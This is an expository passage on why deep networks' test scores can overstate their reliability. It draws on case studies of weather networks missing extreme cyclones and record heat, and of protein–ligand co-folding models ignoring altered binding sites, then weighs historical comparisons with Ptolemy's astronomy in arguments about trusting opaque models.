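A distribution shift breaks the third condition. Often only the mix of cases changes. Suppose that a weather network gives a bad forecast in 1% of ordinary cases and in 60% of cases near a tropical cyclone (a hurricane or typhoon). Cyclones occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations, according to a figure cited by Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* If the test has the same share of cyclones, the network's overall error rate is

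0.995 × 1% + 0.005 × 60% = 1.3%.

A coastal warning service that consults the network mainly in bad weather might have cyclones in 20% of its cases. Its error rate would be

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%.

That is nearly ten times as high, although the network is the same. A developer who knows the error rate for each kind of case can recalculate the average for any mix, but nobody can do this for a kind of case that the test leaves out. A test on a million cases with no cyclones would have a margin of 0.14 points but give no information about cyclones.

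### Right once and right every time

Even without a shift, an average score may be the wrong measure for a particular user. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) distinguishes a benchmark score, which summarises behaviour on selected tasks, from reliability, the probability that a model will work without failure in future use under stated conditions.

A model's score can be much lower when it has to answer correctly every time rather than just once. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. On a single try, the five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and variants, their average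 fell to 85.8%. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding at least once and succeeding consistently ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

A model that is right 97% of the time and errs at random will get four answers in a row right 89% of the time (0.97⁴), and 50 in a row only 22% of the time. A lower score on a run of questions therefore need not indicate a hidden weakness, but it matters to anyone who wants to automate a task with many steps.

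The exam's scores also do not estimate how often these models fail on everyday questions, and the error bound does not apply to such questions. This is because the researchers kept a starting question only if at least one of five earlier models had got it wrong in at least one of four tries.

### Equal scores from different rules

Suppose two networks predict floods from upstream rainfall and the river level at a gauge, and rainfall and river level always rise together in the data. One network may learn to rely on the rainfall and the other on the gauge. They will score the same because rainfall and river level also rise together in the held-out data. They will disagree when an operator opens a dam in dry weather and the river rises without rain.

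Machine-learning researchers use the term underspecification for cases where the data and the training method don't determine which of several rules a network adopts. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues made the problem widely known in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), which showed that networks differing only in their random starting weights can score alike on held-out data but behave differently under other conditions.

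The same problem affects neuroscientists who fit flexible models to brain recordings and treat a good model's structure as a hypothesis about how the brain works. In *Moving beyond generalization to accurate interpretation of flexible models*, Genkin and Engel (2020) tested this practice on artificial data from systems whose workings they knew. Many of the models their program found during fitting predicted the data equally well but did not match the true system. According to Nautilus' *AI Is Helping Scientists Explain the Brain*, the models that predicted best were sometimes the least like the true system. In Neuroscience News' *How to Figure Out What You Don’t Know*, Engel compares such models to the Earth-centred model of the planets.

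The likely reason is noise. Neurons fire brief pulses at irregular times, so a recording is a rough sample of the activity behind it, and a flexible model can add features that fit the irregularities without lowering its score much. Which model ranks first can then depend on luck. If 20 models all have a true error rate of 10% and err independently, the best one on a test of 10,000 cases will typically score about half a percentage point above their average.

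Genkin and Engel instead compared models fitted to different samples of the data and looked for features that recurred. Noise differs from sample to sample, so the features it produces tend not to recur. This method cannot remove an error that every sample shares, such as the coincidence between rain and river level in the flood example.

More recent work finds the same problem in other settings. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) compares twenty networks as models of how people pick the odd one out of three objects. It simulates answers from one network, fits all twenty to them and checks whether the source network fits best. Giving the networks more freedom to reweight their internal features improved their predictions but made the source network harder to identify. *Computation-through-Dynamics Toolkit*, which supplies simulated brain data for such tests, therefore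 scores a model separately for reproducing held-out activity and for avoiding features absent from the simulated system.

### Weather networks without the strongest storms

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) deliberately created a distribution shift. A gray swan is an extreme event that is physically possible but absent from the records. Their network, FourCastNet, takes 20 variables describing the global atmosphere and predicts their values six hours later. Feeding each prediction back in as the next input extends the forecast to several days. The training data came from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model.

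The lower the air pressure at a cyclone's centre, the stronger the storm. The researchers removed every training sample in which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, a threshold that roughly corresponds to cyclones of Categories 3 to 5 on the five-step scale. This removed a quarter of the data. For comparison, they made a training set of the same size by removing other samples at random, and two more that each left out the strong storms of one ocean. They trained five networks on each of these four sets and five on the full data, using different random starting weights, and tested all 25 on 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

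| Removed from the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | fairly good, but somewhat too weak |
| A random quarter, sparing the strong cyclones | about the same |
| All strong cyclones | far too weak |
| Strong cyclones in the western Pacific | in between, for storms there |
| Strong cyclones in the North Atlantic | in between, for storms there |

The random removal shows that the smaller amount of data was not the cause. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, the researchers ran 255 forecasts with each type of network, from slightly different starting conditions. Almost all the forecasts from networks trained with strong storms reached Category 5. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, the hurricane weakened at first and did not come close to its real strength within five days. When the researchers started these networks from a storm stronger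 than any in their training data, the storm again weakened in the forecasts.

The usual scores did not reveal the defect. The networks trained without strong storms did about as well as the others on global weather, tropical weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms. They predicted that Lee would be an ordinary, moderately strong cyclone, and nothing in their forecasts indicated a mistake.

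Training on storms that work the same way helped the networks. The researchers had left storms from outside the tropics in the training data, but these made no difference, even though their pressure is often just as low. Such storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones get theirs from the heat that water vapour releases as it condenses. Strong cyclones from another ocean did help. For 3 of the 13 western Pacific storms, the networks trained without strong western Pacific cyclones did about as well as those trained on everything.

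Forecasts of the storm that flooded Dubai in April 2024 gave a similar result. Averaged over an area 100 kilometres square, 60 millimetres of rain fell in 12 hours, while the most in the training data for that area was 33 millimetres. *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports that two networks, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast more than 50 millimetres five days ahead. A third, FuXi, got the timing and place right but stayed below 33. The paper concludes that the networks had learned from comparable and heavier storms of the same type elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere, and it reports no evidence that they had extrapolated from weaker ones. This evidence is less direct than that from the cyclone experiment, because retraining GraphCast or AIFS from scratch without the similar storms would have cost too much.

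### Record weather and newer networks

Training with some strong examples does not fully solve the problem. *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) covers every case in 2018 and 2020 in which heat, cold or wind broke the local record for that month since 1979. It counts 162,751 heat records in 2020 alone, although one heatwave can set many of them. GraphCast and FuXi usually forecast temperature more accurately over all weather than HRES, the leading physics-based model, but HRES was better on the records at almost every forecast range.

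The networks predicted temperatures that were too low during record heat and too high during record cold, and the error grew almost in proportion to how far the temperature passed the previous record. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a soft limit near the most extreme value in the training data.

Part of the error may come from the training goal. Developers often train single-forecast networks, such as GraphCast, to minimise squared error, which rewards predicting the average of the possible outcomes. If there is a 30% chance of a record 40 °C and a 70% chance of 35 °C, the best single forecast by this measure is 0.3 × 40 + 0.7 × 35 = 36.5 °C. That forecast will be too low whenever the temperature reaches 40 °C, even if the network has the probabilities right.

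Newer networks avoid this by producing many possible forecasts instead of one. Chalumeau and colleagues compared three of them with IFS-ENS, the leading physics-based system of this kind. In 2025 Google's FGN forecast a cyclone's position better than IFS-ENS for about 90% of 41 storms. It also placed the strongest winds more accurately, though the peak winds it forecast were still too weak. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a network whose training data included a database of observed cyclones. For storms from 2023 to 2025, its forecasts of path, strength and size were as accurate as those that leading operational models made at least a day later.

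Networks are therefore not inherently weak at forecasting cyclone strength. But both FGN and WeatherNext Cyclones had strong cyclones in their training data, so their success does not show that a network can predict storms stronger than any it was trained on.

Other evidence suggests that weather networks learn some physics. FGN's training scored each variable and place separately and never directly rewarded a correct relation between wind and pressure. Its storms still reproduced that relation once Chalumeau and colleagues corrected for the errors in each variable. The cyclone study by Sun and colleagues cites Hakim and Masanam, who found that networks could predict how the atmosphere would respond to local disturbances unlike any pattern in the training data, and Rackow and others, who found fairly robust short-term forecasts in a changed climate. But according to *Robustness Test for AI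 Forecasting of Hurricane Florence Using FourCastNetv2* (2025), networks tested under unfamiliar conditions showed a bias towards the climate of their training data.

These findings are compatible with the failure on Category 5 storms. Hakim and Masanam's disturbances were unusual in shape but not extreme in strength, and a network may have learned how air responds to a disturbance without learning how the strongest cyclones intensify.

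### Molecules that stay in place

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein at a pocket called the binding site. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and those lining the pocket hold the drug, or ligand, by their shape and electric charge. Since 2024, networks such as AlphaFold 3 have predicted the structure of the protein and the position of the ligand together. On one common benchmark, AlphaFold 3 placed about 81% of ligands within 0.2 nanometres of their true position, roughly the width of an atom. The best earlier network placed 38% that accurately.

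In *Investigating whether deep learning models for co-folding learn the physics*, Masters, Mahmoud and Lill (2025) altered binding sites so that the ligand should no longer fit. They began with the protein CDK2 and its ligand ATP, the molecule that carries energy in cells, and replaced the 11 amino acids touching the ATP in three ways. They gave the altered proteins to AlphaFold 3 and three similar networks. As a control, they simulated the forces between the atoms and measured how often the ATP stayed in the binding site.

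| Change to the binding site | ATP in the pocket, by simulation | Networks' predictions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | all four put ATP in the pocket |
| Smallest amino acid throughout | 42% | all four keep almost the same position |
| Bulky, water-repelling amino acids | 0% | two keep ATP wholly inside, the others near or partly inside |
| Amino acids with opposite properties | 0% | ATP stays in the original pocket |

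The second row is weak evidence against the networks, because the simulation also often kept the ATP in place. The last two rows are much stronger evidence. In some of those predictions, atoms of the protein even overlapped with atoms of the ATP.

The researchers then made the same changes to 285 protein–ligand pairs and ran AlphaFold 3 on them. Where its confidence score was above 80, the network placed 78% of the ligands correctly in the unaltered proteins. After the changes, it still placed between 42% and 52% in the original position, more than half of those it had placed correctly before. A high confidence score did little to distinguish these ligands from the rest.

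Changing the ligand instead gave mixed results. The researchers modified glucose, which one protein holds by hydrogen bonds, to block those bonds one at a time. In the simulation, the glucose was in the pocket 91% of the time at first, 81% after one change and 6% after two. AlphaFold 3 moved it out gradually. Another network, Chai-1, moved it out completely after the first change, when it was still mostly in place in the simulation. The networks respond to some chemical changes, but not reliably by the right amount.

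Masters and colleagues suggest a plausible cause. The networks rely heavily on a protein's known relatives, which a program looks up in a database. Changing 11 of CDK2's roughly 300 amino acids hardly affects that search, so the network receives nearly the same information. Relying on relatives works well for natural proteins, because related proteins usually have similar pockets, but badly when someone has altered the pocket.

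*Evaluating generalization in protein–ligand cofolding methods* reports that the accuracy of these networks on ordinary proteins also correlates strongly with how similar a case is to their training data. A benchmark full of cases similar to the training data will therefore overstate how well a network will do on a new kind of target. *On the generalization and usability of cofolding models for GPCR drug discovery* raises this concern about AlphaFold 3's published scores.

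A network that does poorly on a test can still be useful for finding drugs. *Large-scale prospective evaluation of co-folding across hundreds of Mac1–ligand complexes* notes that structures from the older AlphaFold 2 had seemed less suitable than laboratory structures when researchers tried to reproduce known results with them. But when researchers searched for new ligands, the two kinds of structure led to similar numbers of ligands, of similar quality.

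### What the available checks can detect

Testing by region or condition can reveal a weakness that an average hides, if someone thinks of the right condition. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the network Pangu-Weather predicted typhoon paths better overall than physics-based models, but did worse on rare sudden turns. Rare conditions also provide few test cases. With 20 storms, the error bound's margin is 30 percentage points, even if every storm counts as an independent case. With 41 storms, the margin is 21 points, so FGN's success on about 90% of them supports a true success rate of at least 69%.

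Physical constraints catch impossible predictions but not possible ones that happen to be wrong. In a tropical cyclone above the lowest layer of air, the inward push of the pressure nearly balances the effects of the wind's circular motion and the Earth's rotation:

*g* × slope = *V*²/*r* + *fV*.

Here *g* is the acceleration of gravity, *V* the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre and *f* a number that depends on latitude. The slope is that of a surface of equal pressure. At latitude 20°, a wind of 50 metres a second 50 kilometres from the centre requires a slope of 5.4 metres per kilometre. Sun and colleagues found that FourCastNet's cyclones broke this rule within about 200 kilometres of the centre, whether or not the training data had included strong storms. The check would have flagged both the networks that forecast Hurricane Lee well and those that missed it. In the protein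 experiments, counting overlapping atoms would have exposed some of the bad predictions, but not those in which the researchers had reversed the ligand's electric charge. Those predictions contained no overlaps, even though the ligand never stayed in place in the simulation.

Altered inputs can show whether a prediction depends on something it should depend on, such as the shape of a binding site. The tester has to know the right response, which is why the protein researchers needed simulations. Altered inputs can also produce new extremes to study. In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) used a computer to search for small changes to the starting conditions of Hurricane Fiona of 2022 that would make it behave like Hurricane Sandy of 2012. The resulting storm had a path similar to Sandy's and a central pressure more than 20 hectopascals lower. No such storm has been observed, so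 nobody can compare the forecast with a real outcome. Running the same starting conditions through an independent physics-based model would be a useful test.

Disagreement among models is an easily computed warning sign that works well when equally good networks have learned different rules. The two flood networks would disagree as soon as the dam opened. The method fails when the networks share a gap in their training data. All five networks trained without strong cyclones forecast that Hurricane Lee would weaken, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. Zhang and colleagues likewise found that GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi tend to make errors on the same record-breaking events. Comparing a network with a physics-based model is more informative, because the two are less likely to be wrong for the same reason.

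Of these checks, only monitoring draws its cases from actual use, so it can detect shifts that nobody anticipated. It requires someone to find out the right answers. A weather service has them within days, while a drug company may wait months for a laboratory result. Under the bound, measuring the error rate in use to within one percentage point with 95% confidence requires about 18,400 independent cases.

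Monitoring also detects a failure only after it has happened. If a network makes no errors in 1,000 independent cases, its user can be 95% confident that the error rate under those conditions is below 0.3%. But trains crossed the Dee Bridge safely for months before it fell, and an error-free record in calm weather is no evidence of how a network will perform in hurricanes. *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* recommends that any claim of reliability state whose requirements it covers, the conditions it applies to, its uncertainty and the model version. The version matters because an update can change the network's errors and make the old record out of date.

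## The argument from past false models to distrust of deep networks

Several scientists and philosophers have compared deep networks with older models, most often from astronomy. Most argue that good predictions cannot replace an understanding of what produces the observations, though their reasons differ. Few conclude that people should stop using networks.

### Babylonian predictors and Greek speculators

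In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, the computer scientist Pearl (2018) borrows a comparison that the philosopher Stephen Toulmin made in 1961. Toulmin contrasted Babylonian astronomers, who predicted well without a model of the heavens, with early Greek thinkers, who predicted worse but speculated boldly. Some Greeks, for example, thought the stars were small holes through which people saw celestial fire. In Pearl's view, this habit of speculating led Eratosthenes to measure the Earth, which "would never have occurred to a Babylonian curve-fitter".

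Eratosthenes compared two places in Egypt about 5,000 stadia apart (a stadion was a Greek unit of length). At noon on the summer solstice, the Sun was overhead at the southern one and 7.2° from overhead at the northern one. Assuming a round Earth and a very distant Sun, he calculated that the Earth's circumference was 50 × 5,000 = 250,000 stadia, since 7.2° is a fiftieth of a circle. He needed these speculative assumptions to get an answer, and the answer was right because they were true. Someone who believed in a flat Earth could have used the same measurements to conclude that the Sun was about 40,000 stadia (5,000/tan 7.2°) above the ground.

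Pearl's main argument doesn't depend on the Greeks. He sorts questions into three levels: what one observation indicates about another, what would happen if someone intervened, and what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He argues that observations alone cannot answer questions at the last two levels. Suppose half of a hospital's patients are severely ill, and doctors give a drug to 80% of the severe cases and 20% of the mild ones. The table shows how many patients recover.

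| Patients | With the drug | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 90% | 80% |
| Severe cases | 50% | 40% |
| All, as the hospital records them | 58% | 72% |
| All, if everyone or no one got the drug | 70% | 60% |

A network that learns only who took the drug and who recovered will correctly predict 58% and 72% on held-out records. A manager who therefore withdrew the drug would lower the recovery rate, because the drug helps both groups. The last row comes from a formula that Pearl uses:

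P(recovery | do(drug)) = Σ P(recovery | drug, *z*) P(*z*),

where "do" means that someone imposes the treatment and *z* is the severity of the illness. To use it, one has to know that severity affects both the treatment and the recovery, and the records do not establish that. The limit applies to passive observation, so a network trained on randomised trials could predict the drug's effect.

In *Radical Empiricism and Machine Learning Research*, Pearl (2021) proposes combining fitted models with causal knowledge rather than abandoning them. The Babylonian comparison concerns models with no explanation, so by itself it is not evidence about models with false explanations.

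### Epicycles and the brain

In *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?*, an essay for The Transmitter, the neuroscientist Zador (2026) thinks AI offers neuroscience what Ptolemy's epicycles offered astronomy, accurate prediction without understanding. He considers a theory to be a compressed description, short enough for people to work through in their heads, such as Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley's description of a nerve impulse with four variables. He concedes that the public pays for treatments and might not mind going without understanding. He still wants it, mainly because of the orbit experiment by Vafa and colleagues, whose network, he writes, "could never send a rocket to the moon".

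Zador is wrong that astronomers kept adding epicycles. His claim that accuracy barely improved when Newton replaced Ptolemy is at best misleading, because accuracy improved greatly in between, when Kepler's tables cut the worst errors for Mars from about 5° to a few minutes of arc. Kepler needed Tycho's observations for this, but he also needed a truer account of the orbits. The actual history therefore supports Zador's case for understanding better than his version does.

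Chirimuuta (2020), in *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, describes a more recent false model. To let a paralysed person move a cursor by thought, researchers record neurons in the motor cortex and calculate the intended direction from their firing. For nearly three decades they used a method that assumes each neuron has a preferred direction and that its firing varies as the cosine of the angle between that direction and the intended one. The method represents each neuron as an arrow in its preferred direction, with a length proportional to the neuron's firing above average, and adds the arrows to estimate the intended direction.

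Suppose four neurons prefer right, up, left and down, and the person intends to move 30° above rightward. Their signals are 0.87, 0.50, −0.87 and −0.50. The arrows add up to 1.73 to the right and 1.00 upward, which gives the correct angle of 30°. But the method also assumes that neurons' preferences are evenly spread, and they are not. With twice as many neurons for right and left, the sum is 3.46 to the right and 1.00 upward, an angle of only 16°. Chirimuuta reports that this bias matters little when the method controls movement in real time. A likely reason is that a person who sees the cursor going too low can aim higher.

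Newer decoders use networks, which have been faster and more accurate in the laboratory and cope better with day-to-day changes in the neurons. In vision research, networks trained on how neurons in the eye respond to random flicker predicted their responses to natural scenes fairly well, but the simpler models did not. In this case, the models that people could understand failed outside simple conditions while the opaque ones did well, which is the opposite of what the comparison with Ptolemy would suggest.

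Chirimuuta is concerned that the networks do not reveal why neurons respond as they do. On her account, scientists understand a model if they can tell, without calculating, roughly how it will behave, and a simplified, false model can give them that ability. If she is right, a model can be understandable or reliable without being both.

### Forecasting from past records alone

The philosopher Hykel Hosni and the physicist Angelo Vulpiani have a mathematical reason to doubt prediction from data alone. Hosni and Vulpiani (2017), in *Forecasting in Light of Big Data*, consider the method of finding a past state that closely resembles the present one and predicting that the same things will follow. The Babylonian rule for Venus works this way. If *D* independent numbers describe the state, and each has to match to within a fraction *ε* of its range, the record must contain roughly

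(1/*ε*)^*D*

observations. For a match within 5%, three numbers require 20³ = 8,000 observations, and ten require 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion. At one observation an hour, that is 11 months in the first case and more than a billion years in the second. Tides can be predicted from past records because few numbers matter. The meteorologist Edward Lorenz tried the method on North American weather in the 1960s and concluded that the records probably contained no good matches.

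Weather forecasters succeeded by calculating how air moves. Their first equations were too accurate, because they also described fast waves that do not affect the weather. Jule Charney and John von Neumann had to find simpler equations that left those waves out. Hosni and Vulpiani (2018) add in *Data science and the art of modelling* that scientists who give up models may also lose the means of finding and correcting errors.

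*Digging deeper with deep learning?* recounts that by 2021 a group of 32 networks could forecast the weather almost as accurately as established methods. Newer networks are often more accurate than the leading physics-based models. The formula is still correct, but it assumes that the forecaster must match the whole state at once. Suppose that ten reservoirs drain independently, each at a rate that depends on its own level. Matching all ten levels to within 5% takes trillions of observations, but about 20 are enough to learn how one reservoir drains. Similarly, a weather network can learn how air behaves in one region and apply that to other regions.

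Many of these networks train on reconstructions of past weather that a physics-based model helped to produce, so they do not learn from data alone. Hosni and Vulpiani's warning against doing without theory has therefore held up better than their doubts about learning to forecast from records.

### Evidence from outside the model

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, denies that opacity is what mainly prevents people from learning about the world from a network. She blames link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting the patterns in a model to what happens in the world. Her three examples are about equally opaque:

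- One network detects melanoma, a skin cancer, in photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is related to cancer, so the network can help explain why a particular mole needs a biopsy.
- Deep Patient, trained on the records of about 700,000 people, predicts 78 medical conditions. It had trouble with uncomplicated diabetes, which should have been easy. Its developers suspected that this was because doctors test for diabetes at routine check-ups, so having had the test reveals little. The network may partly have been tracking doctors' decisions to order tests.
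- A third network guessed sexual orientation from dating-site photographs. Given five pictures each of a gay man and a straight man, it identified which was which 91% of the time. Its developers took this as support for a theory about hormones before birth, but the network also picked up grooming habits and ways of posing, which those hormones do not explain.

Sullivan writes about understanding, but link uncertainty also matters when deciding whether to rely on a model. If Deep Patient tracks doctors' decisions, its predictions could get worse when a hospital changes its testing policy, even if the patients' health stays the same.

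Sullivan's examples do not show that opacity is harmless. Even if a mole's appearance indicates cancer, a particular network may not use the relevant features, just as a network meant to recognise wolves may be recognising the snow behind them. She replies that researchers can check this indirectly by mapping which parts of a picture affect the answer. This method can reveal that a network relies on snow, but an irrelevant pattern spread over thousands of medical entries is much harder to recognise.

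### The argument in premises

These authors do not all make the same argument, but one can build a general argument from their comparisons:

1. Some past models predicted accurately although their accounts of the mechanism were false.
2. Those models failed when people applied them to new conditions or new quantities.
3. Their earlier accuracy gave no warning of this.
4. Deep networks resemble those models in the relevant ways.

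The modest conclusion is that a network's accuracy does not justify using it under untested conditions. The strong conclusion, that people should not rely on opaque models at all, needs a further premise, such as that people should rely only on models whose mechanism they know to be correct.

The modest conclusion follows from the limits of any test score, so it hardly depends on the history. The historical cases are useful mainly because they show how a model can go wrong outside the range it was tested on, and how long the error can go unnoticed.

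Habaraduwa (2024), in *Inductive Models for Artificial Intelligence Systems are Insufficient without Good Explanations*, comes closest to the missing premise. He argues that a model fitted to examples can always fail on a case unlike them, whereas a good explanation extends to conditions nobody has observed. He uses the physicist David Deutsch's test that a good explanation must be hard to vary. The Greek myth that attributes winter to the goddess Demeter fails this test because any other god would explain winter just as well.

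Ptolemy's model does rather well on this test, because changing any of its five numbers for Mars usually spoils the fit somewhere. Yet its account of the planets was false, so being hard to vary does not guarantee that an explanation is true. Habaraduwa also contrasts the billions of parameters in a network with the six that Carl Friedrich Gauss fitted to predict the position of the asteroid Ceres. Gauss needed only six parameters and 22 observations because Kepler's laws had already given him the shape of the orbit. His success is evidence for combining fitting with theory, as Pearl recommends.

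### Did the models fail because they were false?

The first premise is true, as Ptolemy's planetary circles show. The second is true of many cases in this history, but people remember those cases partly because they ended in failure. Suppose scientists extended 100 models with false accounts and 100 with true accounts to new conditions, and 30 of the first group and 20 of the second failed. A book about famous false models that failed would include only the 30 failures. The useful comparison is between the two failure rates, 30% and 20%, but nobody has counted real cases this way.

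A second kind of selection arises because historians can call a model false only after someone has discovered that it is, often through failed predictions. A false model whose predictions had never failed might still be taught as true.

Models whose explanations are broadly true also fail outside their range. Elastic theory describes bending correctly but badly underestimates the load that breaks a cast-iron bar. Newton's physics, in which time passes at the same rate everywhere, is accurate enough for nearly all engineering but not for satellite navigation. If engineers did not correct for relativity, the clocks on navigation satellites would gain about 38 microseconds a day on ground clocks, and light travels 11 kilometres in that time.

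A true mechanism still helps, because it lets people work out what should happen in untried conditions. Halley could predict a comet's return, while Ptolemy's model gave his successors no such help with comets. The designers of the Britannia Bridge could allow for weight growing faster than strength. A model's falsehood tends to matter most when someone uses it to calculate a new quantity, as Ptolemy did when he calculated the Moon's distance from his theory of its longitude.

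False models and formulas with no mechanism have also been useful for a long time. Sailors used tide tables for centuries without a correct theory of tides, and water engineers still use the Hazen–Williams formula. This is partly because users mostly stayed within the range where the models worked, and partly because many errors did little harm. Astronomers' tables could misplace Mars by 5° without endangering anyone, but a railway girder that fails under a train can kill people.

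### Did anything warn their users?

The third premise is true if it refers only to the scores people were using. Kepler's first model of Mars, for example, passed its test at opposition even though it put the centre of the orbit in the wrong place. But there were other signs of error. Ptolemy's theory implied that the Moon doubled in apparent width, and anyone could see that it did not. Several suspension bridges had moved in the wind before the one at Tacoma Narrows collapsed.

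The pattern of a model's errors can also point to a flaw when their average size does not. When Kepler moved the centre of Mars's orbit to the halfway point, the remaining errors of up to 8 minutes of arc rose and fell with the planet's position, whereas errors of observation would have been scattered around the orbit. The errors of neural networks that forecast weather also follow a pattern in record heat and cold. A graph of the errors against temperature would show this pattern, but an average over all weather hides it.

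Warnings help only if someone looks for them and takes them seriously. The tables' large errors for Mars recurred every 32 years, but apparently nobody noticed for centuries. The third premise should therefore be weakened to the claim that accuracy on the usual test may give no warning, and that users may overlook the warnings that exist.

### How far networks resemble Ptolemy's model

A reader of the *Almagest* could see what each part of Ptolemy's model was for. When Kepler found that a circle with an equant could not fit both the longitudes and the latitudes of Mars, only a few parts could be at fault. Ibn al-Shatir could replace the model's mechanism for the Moon and keep the predicted longitudes nearly unchanged. A deep network is harder to repair in this way. *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models* (2023) argues that what a network represents is mostly spread across the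 whole network rather than divided into stable local parts. If so, there may be no single part to correct when a network underestimates strong cyclones.

This difference makes the case against networks stronger than the historical comparison suggests, but people can inspect a model and still miss its errors. Astronomers could read every number in Ptolemy's model of Mars for some fourteen centuries, but they needed better observations and new ideas to identify what was wrong.

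Networks are also much easier to experiment on. Researchers retrained networks with strong cyclones removed from the training data and found out directly what those storms had contributed. Nobody could have tested Ptolemy's reliance on observations of Mars by having him develop his model again without them. Researchers can also change an input or overwrite a network's internal numbers and see how the prediction changes.

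Another difference is that Ptolemy offered an account of the heavens along with his calculations, while a network comes with no such account. The essay *Gears vs Behavior* describes a hypothetical model that predicts very precisely how far a wheel will turn when someone turns a crank. Two different gearboxes could produce the same motion, and the model does not specify which one is inside, so it is not wrong about the gears.

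Any false explanation of a network has to come from the people who use or describe it. A chemist may assume that a network places a drug in a protein by calculating the forces between atoms, and may then trust it with an altered protein for which those forces would be decisive. The experiments on altered binding sites showed that this trust would often be misplaced. The harm comes from applying a model to new kinds of cases because of an unchecked explanation, and it can happen however accurate the network is on ordinary proteins.

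Networks also have far more parameters. The transformer trained on orbits had 109 million weights, compared with Ptolemy's five numbers for Mars, so a good fit to its training examples would be very weak evidence that it had learned anything general. Its accuracy on held-out solar systems is much better evidence, and astronomers before Tycho seldom made comparable tests. Developers can also retrain a network once they know what is missing, whereas Ptolemy's wrong rate of precession affected tables for centuries. But someone must first notice the error and have data to correct it, and developers have no data on storms stronger than any yet observed.

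The fourth premise is therefore only partly true. Networks and Ptolemy's model can both be accurate on familiar cases and wrong on new ones, but they differ in how people find and correct the errors. Researchers can now test networks directly, so experiments such as those on cyclones and proteins are better evidence of how reliable networks are than any resemblance to Ptolemy's model.

### From caution to refusal

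Even if all four premises were true, refusing to use a network would make sense only if the alternative were better. Suppose that an opaque model is wrong in 3% of cases within its tested range and 60% of cases outside it, while a transparent model is wrong in 10% and 20%. If a fraction *q* of the cases falls outside the range, the two make equally many errors when

0.03(1 − *q*) + 0.6*q* = 0.1(1 − *q*) + 0.2*q*,

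which gives *q* = 0.15. The opaque model makes fewer errors unless more than 15% of the cases are unfamiliar. If an error outside the range costs ten times as much as one inside it, the limit falls to 1.7%.

These figures are invented, but they show that the decision depends on how often unfamiliar cases arise, how badly each model handles them, and how much harm an error does. The strong conclusion leaves out all three. It is most reasonable where unfamiliar cases are dangerous and nobody can estimate how common they are. Even there, a transparent model is safer only if it handles those cases better, which transparency does not ensure.

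### Answers that people can check

The strong conclusion also fails where people can check an answer without knowing how the network found it. If a network factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the answer by multiplying the two numbers, even if the network arrived at it by chance.

Machine-checked proofs apply this to much harder problems. Google DeepMind's system AlphaProof solved three of the six problems from the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer program can check every step. By 2026 AI systems were producing machine-checked proofs of new results in research mathematics. People who rely on such a proof have to trust the checking program and make sure that the formal statement it checked means what they think it means, but they don't have to trust the network that wrote the proof.

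A proof also has a definite range of validity. For example, a proof might show that a program cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. The theorem would cover every such input, including those nobody has tried, but not larger ones. A score on held-out data doesn't provide that certainty or such a sharp limit.

Scientists often use networks similarly, to suggest what to test. Duede (2022), in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery*, argues that philosophers' pessimism about opaque models overlooks this use. Suppose one in 1,000 randomly chosen compounds binds to a protein, compared with one in ten of the compounds a network suggests. Although 90% of the network's suggestions are wrong, testing them instead of random compounds cuts the expected number of laboratory tests per success from 1,000 to 10. The tests identify the wrong suggestions, but they can't reveal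 binding compounds that the network failed to suggest.

Checking a prediction against the outcome helps much less when the outcome comes too late to act on. A coastal town has to decide whether to evacuate before it can see whether a deep network's hurricane forecast was right. It can compare the forecast with one from a physics-based model, but if the two disagree, someone still has to decide which to believe.
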